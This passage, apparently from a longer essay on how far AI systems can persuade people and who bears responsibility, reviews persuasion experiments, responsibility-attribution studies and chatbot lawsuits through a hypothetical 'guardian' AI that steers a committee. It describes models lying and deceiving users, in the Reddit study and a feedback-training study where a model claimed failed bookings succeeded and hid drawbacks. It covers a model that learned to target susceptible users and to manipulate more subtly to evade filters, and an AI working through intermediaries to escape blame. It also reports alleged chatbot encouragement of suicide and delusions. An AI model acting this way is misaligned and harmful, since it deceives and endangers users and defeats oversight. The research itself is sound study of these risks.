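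Adding claims seems to bring diminishing returns. In the debater experiments, an increase from about 12 claims to about 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If each further tripling adds the same amount, as the researchers' fitted line suggests, gaining another 4 points would take about 114 claims in total, or about eight a minute for 15 minutes. Few people could read claims that fast, let alone check them.

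Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that say human psychology sets hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of what they had tried would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for their average condition. Persuasion is also hard to practice. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but a persuader presumably has to learn from real people, which is slow and expensive.

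The Oxford academic Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he thinks, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experimenters paid people to sit and chat, which no election campaign can do. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods but not drastically so. A guardian, though, would have no trouble getting the committee's attention, because the members come to it with questions and it sometimes warns of deadly viruses.

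The first argument against a ceiling on AI persuasion is that the experiments allowed the AI to do very little. It usually had fifteen minutes to persuade a stranger by text, and ethical rules limited what it could try. Linch describes a study with fewer ethical limits, in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on a Reddit forum for changing one's mind. Its accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. Contractors paid by OpenAI to rate the same model's arguments had put it ahead of only about 78% of users. The two figures measure different things, and the Reddit accounts lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, which a truthful guardian could not do. Still, the comparison suggests that careful experiments can underestimate how persuasive a system is.

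The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points came out less than eight months apart. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. There are probably better ways to pick the best reply than the one they used, since it chose only among drafts that followed the same strategy.

Many people know someone, perhaps an aunt or a priest, who could talk them into almost anything, but this person is different for each of them. A machine that could fill that role for every listener would be more persuasive than any human, even if it used only techniques that people already have.

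The case for a ceiling seems fairly strong for one conversation with a stranger but is much weaker for years of advice from a trusted source, which none of these experiments tested. Even a low ceiling would not protect the committee very well. If no persuader could move a member by more than 15.9 points, the guardian would still win about 84% of the time under the table's crude assumptions.

### Systems that learned to use their users

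Persuasion contests cannot show whether a system would look for ways to act through people on its own, because the researchers told the AI to persuade. Training experiments are more informative. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They trained it further to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users played by other AI models, without telling it to manipulate anyone.

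In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it closely resembles the guardian's position because the model's reward depended on somebody else's decision. Training therefore taught the model to change that decision.

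The model could also learn whom to manipulate. In a version where users discussed personal problems, only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An inspector reading conversations at random would need to read about 50, on average, to find one with a susceptible user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

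Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing safety examples into the training data, and by using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from it. The filter worked better than the examples, but in some settings the model being trained responded by learning subtler manipulation. Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict this shift.

The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. An AI model wrote the descriptions of the susceptible users and was told to hint that they were gullible or dependent, so the model in training had clear signs to look for. The experiments show that a model can learn to gain reward by influencing people when the reward favours doing so, but not how often real people could be influenced this way. The model also did not need to plan. It produced some replies by chance that earned approval, and training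 made those replies more common, whereas a guardian might work out in advance how to influence people.

Training on real people's reactions has produced something much milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for replies likely to earn a "love" reaction. The most heavily trained version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This is harmless, but the process is the same, since the model found something that made people react that way and did it more often.

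### People for hire

A system can also act through people by paying them. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job advertisements in February 2026 from RentAHuman, the website in Krook's cold Pepsi example. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay across the site was $25 per worker.

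Some of the advertisements look fully automated. One account posted 20, typically 28 seconds apart. Another group of seven asked workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where software would collect them. A coding assistant's account advertised for help with programming and design, and Mehta and Deshkumar think the developer using the assistant may not have known about it. They also found advertisements for dishonest work, such as creating accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews, though people had posted some of these through the web page.

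Mehta and Deshkumar point out that an advertisement arriving through a software channel may not come from an AI acting alone, because a person can use the same channel. Workers cannot tell the difference either. The website's data labelled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software. This matters for the doctrine of innocent agency because the workers may not know whether they are working for a person.

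The study shows that a system with a little money could find people willing to act for it. It is weaker evidence that optimisation leads systems to look for such people, because the website's makers had built the site to help systems find them, and workers had filled very few of the places on offer.

People can also say no. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. Such a refusal helps most when the system has nobody else to ask, but the median advertisement on RentAHuman attracted 29 applications.

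## How people and courts assign responsibility when a manipulator or chatbot is involved

When someone acts on an AI's advice, other people may later have to decide who was responsible for the result. Hart and Honoré thought the law's ideas about causes rest largely on common sense. A drafter who borrows their formula for a non-interference clause therefore relies on how ordinary people assign causes and blame. Psychologists have studied these judgments in experiments. Courts have also begun to hear cases about people who died, killed or planned to kill after long conversations with a chatbot.

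### Why the influencer's intention matters to people

A test that examines only the committee members cannot distinguish the guardian from the clerk who happened to send the same nine briefings. Phillips and Shaw found in *Manipulating morality* that ordinary people do judge such cases differently.

In their first study, 78 people in the United States read about a government that destroyed its own country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village, stole food and killed people. In one version, the government deliberately caused the shortage so that the workers would attack, and in the other it caused the shortage by blunder. The workers knew nothing of the government's intentions in either version, yet participants blamed them less after the plot (an average rating of 4.35) than after the blunder (5.32).

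In another study, with 334 participants, the government always wanted the workers to attack one particular village. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked that village (an average of 3.89) than when they attacked a different one (4.27). The government's wickedness is unlikely to explain the difference, because participants blamed the government about equally in both versions.

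Phillips and Shaw think that learning of a plan changes what people believe about causes. Participants who read about the plot agreed more strongly that the government had made the workers attack, and this belief statistically explained part of the drop in blame. The drop also appeared in four further samples of between 123 and 405 people, three of which used four different stories. In the last sample, participants thought the situation itself had put equal pressure on people whether or not somebody had planned it.

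By the same logic, people would probably attribute the closure of the research programme more to the guardian than to the clerk. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) gives a better idea of how much more. It reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, using six stories with the same structure. In one story, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man named Cedric falls, hits his head and dies.

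Between experiments, Murray and Lombrozo changed what the tourist and the businessman foresaw and wanted. Participants rated each man's causal role, free will, moral responsibility and blame from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. The table shows the scores across all six stories when the businessman wants Cedric to die.

| What the tourist does | Tourist's score | Businessman's score |
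|---|---|---|
| Foresees that the businessman will jump up, but does not want him to | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Wants him to jump up, but does not foresee the death | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Wants him to jump up, and foresees the death | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Wants the death, and uses the splash of hot coffee to cause it | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Wants the death, and uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 6.5 | 3.6 |

(The rows come from three experiments with different participants, so small differences between them may mean nothing.)

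When the tourist wants the death and uses the coffee, both men's responsibility scores are well above the midpoint of 4. Most people apparently agree with Joel Feinberg that one act can belong to two parties. Only the drug, which bypasses the businessman's reasoning, brings his score below the midpoint. A tailored briefing is more like the coffee, since it changes the information a committee member considers but leaves the reasoning to her. People might therefore hold both the guardian and the members responsible, which the English formula does not allow.

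People also seem to judge an influencer more by what he wants than by what he foresees. In a separate experiment, whether the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump up did not significantly change the businessman's score, and it raised the tourist's own score by only about half a point. Wanting him to jump up raised the tourist's score by about a full point. This would help with over-attribution. People would probably be lenient with the guardian about the hotels that lost bookings after the warning about the freezer, even though it foresaw the losses.

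People seem to think an act can be free even if it is predictable. Murray and Lombrozo cite work by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people distinguished perfect prediction from manipulation.

They explain their results by proposing that people consider how easily the outcome could have failed to happen. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way round it, whereas iron filings blocked from a magnet stay where they are. The more reliably someone's intentions would have produced the outcome in slightly different circumstances, the more responsible that person seems, and the less responsible others seem. On this account, a guardian that considers 10,000 briefings for each member would seem highly responsible, because it could choose another briefing if one wouldn't work.

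These experiments differ from the committee's situation. Participants read short, rather odd stories online, in which nobody used accurate information to persuade anyone. Every story also ended in a death, and people may look less hard for a manipulator when a committee has only taken a lawful vote.

Common-sense judgments of responsibility also have gaps. In the experiment where the tourist wanted only to make the businessman jump, the tourist scored 5.4 if the businessman did not want Cedric to die, but 5.0 if he did. A guardian that worked through the committee member who had long wanted the programme's building might likewise seem a little less responsible. Phillips and Shaw cite earlier studies in which people blamed someone less for a selfish act when he used an intermediary, even if he knew what the intermediary would do and had involved him for that reason. An AI optimising to avoid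 blame could learn to work through intermediaries, especially those who already want the outcome.

### When the influencer is an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which people in Britain and the United States read about a user, an AI system and some hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

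One study varied how much the AI decided for itself. With low agency, the user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts. With medium agency, the user told it only to make money, and it chose hacking. With high agency, it also chose the goal, having inferred that money would increase its influence over society. Participants rated the user as the bigger cause in the low-agency version, with an average of 82 against 62 for the AI. They rated the AI as the bigger cause with medium agency (80 against 51) and high agency (78 against 48). The ratings changed a great deal when the AI chose the crime and hardly changed further when it also chose the goal.

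The next study is the most relevant to a guardian because it reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who instructs whom | Causality of instructor | Causality of hacker | Blame for instructor | Blame for hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make money by hacking" | Human instructs AI | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| "Make money by hacking" | AI instructs human | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
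| "Make money" | Human instructs AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| "Make money" | AI instructs human | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

Participants gave an AI that acted through a person a causality rating about 25 points lower than a person who acted through an AI. When both gave the same instruction to commit the same crime, the person was rated 82 and the AI 56. When the instruction was harmless and the other party thought of the crime, the ratings were 51 and 27.

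Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans. An AI that hacks a bank on request seems to be following orders, whereas a person who hacks one because an AI told them to could easily have refused. This view makes sense for an AI that only gives instructions, but much less for one that can predict what would make each person agree, and none of the studies tested such an AI. If people judged a guardian AI the same way, a clause that relied on their common sense would assign it too little responsibility.

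Two further studies suggest that people assign responsibility differently depending on how the story is told. In one, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version the company skipped its security tests, and in another it ran them and ignored the results. Participants judged the company a major cause in both versions. They also rated the user as less responsible than before, especially when he had asked only for money, while their view of the AI barely changed.

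In the other study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his causality rating fell from 51 to 25 under this description, although he had done the same thing. A guardian also has components, and if someone asked it how the committee came to close the programme, it could choose how many of its components to mention.

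Earlier research on people's attitudes to machines has produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed a farm robot less than a human or a company for the same decision, and judged humans and AI about equally in health care. A drafter could avoid some of this inconsistency by requiring whoever applies the clause to imagine that a human had sent the same briefings for the same purpose. The guardian would then not be blamed less for being a machine, but somebody would still have to establish its purpose.

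### The man who planned to kill the Queen

Krook describes *R v Chail* (2023), an English court case about a crime that a chatbot encouraged. Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man, had created an AI companion called Sarai on the Replika app and talked to it at length. In December 2021 he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise." When he doubted that he could get into the royal residence, it told him he could. Police later arrested him in the grounds. He had climbed in with a grappling hook and was carrying a crossbow.

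According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail committed the crime. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on whether the company behind it was liable. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. That seems right, given how little encouragement English law requires, but the chatbot had no guilty mind that a court could recognise.

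The judge's finding shows that a court can hold a person guilty and still accept that a chatbot helps explain what he did. It does not settle whether an AI's words can cause a free adult's act, because a judge passing sentence already knows whose crime it was and is asking how serious it was and why the offender did it.

Sarai also had very little persuading to do, because Chail brought the plan to the conversation and the chatbot agreed with it. Under Feinberg's test, if a few approving words are enough to encourage a man who already means to kill, the act is still mostly his own. A guardian trying to get the research programme closed, however, might have to persuade people who had never thought of closing it.

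### The American lawsuits

In the United States, families have sued chatbot companies. Carro and Lagnado mention two teenagers who died by suicide, Setzer in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025. Both had formed an intense emotional dependence on a chatbot, Setzer on one from Character.AI and Raine on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and both had told it about their suicidal thoughts. Their deaths led to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*.

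To win such a case, a family has to show that the death would not have happened without the company's conduct. Carro and Lagnado point out that a court also has to pick out the legally important causes from many others, which in these cases might include how closely parents supervised their children and what the authorities did to protect minors.

Orlins, a Manhattan public defender and fierce critic of OpenAI, summarises the complaint in Raine's case in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to the 16-year-old six times as often as he did, presented itself as the only one who understood him, and told him to keep his plans secret from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued.

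OpenAI's reply, filed in November 2025, focused on Raine's own conduct. It said he had broken the terms of service and had used ChatGPT without his parents' consent although he was under 18. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safety measures by claiming to be working on a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was in effect blaming the boy for using the chatbot as it was designed to be used.

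OpenAI's argument resembles the doctrine of the intervening act, because it treats the user's choices as decisive. But that doctrine is at its weakest here, because Lord Bingham listed youth and vulnerability among the reasons to doubt that a choice was free. If the allegation about the 377 messages is true, OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

In other cases, the user killed someone else before killing himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that people he knew were plotting to assassinate him, and that his mother had tried to kill him. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's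 estate is suing in California state court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the son's case because the other case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. This procedural ruling lets both cases continue and does not decide who caused either death.

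Still, the judge's distinction is useful, because the same conversations may have led to two acts, and a court could attribute only one of them to the chatbot's maker. A deliberate killing by an adult would normally break the chain of causation. Soelberg's estate can accept that rule and reply that he was acting on a delusion, much as the policeman in the Cat King case was. But its complaint also describes the delusional world as one he was "more than ready to believe". That phrase helps the estate by making him sound vulnerable, though it also suggests that he might have reached the same beliefs alone.

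Many more people have sued. Orlins counts seven further cases against OpenAI in November 2025, four about suicides and three about delusions that put people in psychiatric care. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a case in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October 2026.

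One of those three comes closest to the patient guardian that slowly shifts people's opinions. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy died in April 2026, and that his parents say he had been happy and healthy, with no history of mental illness. In January he had decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him from the Stoics towards Nietzsche and nihilism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death.

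Habib's family says that police investigators named his long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. If a court accepts this, it will have found that a series of conversations can help cause a death even if no single answer did. But the court could base that finding on Habib's age, 15, without deciding what such conversations can do to a healthy adult.

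### How much carries over to the committee

The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have two advantages that the committee would lack. They are complaining about deaths and breakdowns, which everyone recognises as harm, whereas nobody is injured when a committee closes a research programme. In most of the cases they can also point to the user's youth, illness or delusions, while the committee's members are healthy adults. The plaintiffs are weaker on intention, because nobody supposes ChatGPT aimed to cause Adam Raine's death. The guardian does aim for the closure, so the experiments on intention fit it better than the lawsuits do.

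The lawsuits also come after the event, so a court can read months of saved conversations knowing how they ended. A guardian has to apply its clause to each answer before sending it. OpenAI's flags, as the Raine family describes them, are closer to what a guardian would need, because software checked the messages during the conversation. But the software looked for signs of distress, and a committee member who calmly asks about accidents abroad shows none.

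A claim about bad design, such as the one CBS News reports, is easier to adapt because an inspector can examine a design in advance. But in court the plaintiff still has to show that the design caused the harm, and even a committee that knew exactly what the guardian had done might be unable to show that the briefings changed the vote.

One doctrine in American law, entrapment, restrains a powerful influencer and protects people with no recognised vulnerability. Phillips and Shaw explain that a defendant claiming entrapment must show that a government agent induced him to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Courts consider what he intended before the agent approached him, and whether the inducement would have tempted someone with no inclination to crime. If jurors judge as the participants in the experiments did, they might also care whether the agent meant to bring about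 the crime.

A clause could similarly forbid the guardian to induce decisions that people would not otherwise have made. Police officers can consider such a rule before they approach a suspect, and the guardian could predict better than any officer what people would do if left alone. Enforcing the rule would be harder. Many members who voted for closure would have done so without a briefing, but nobody could tell which ones, so the guardian could claim that any one of them had been inclined to vote that way all along.
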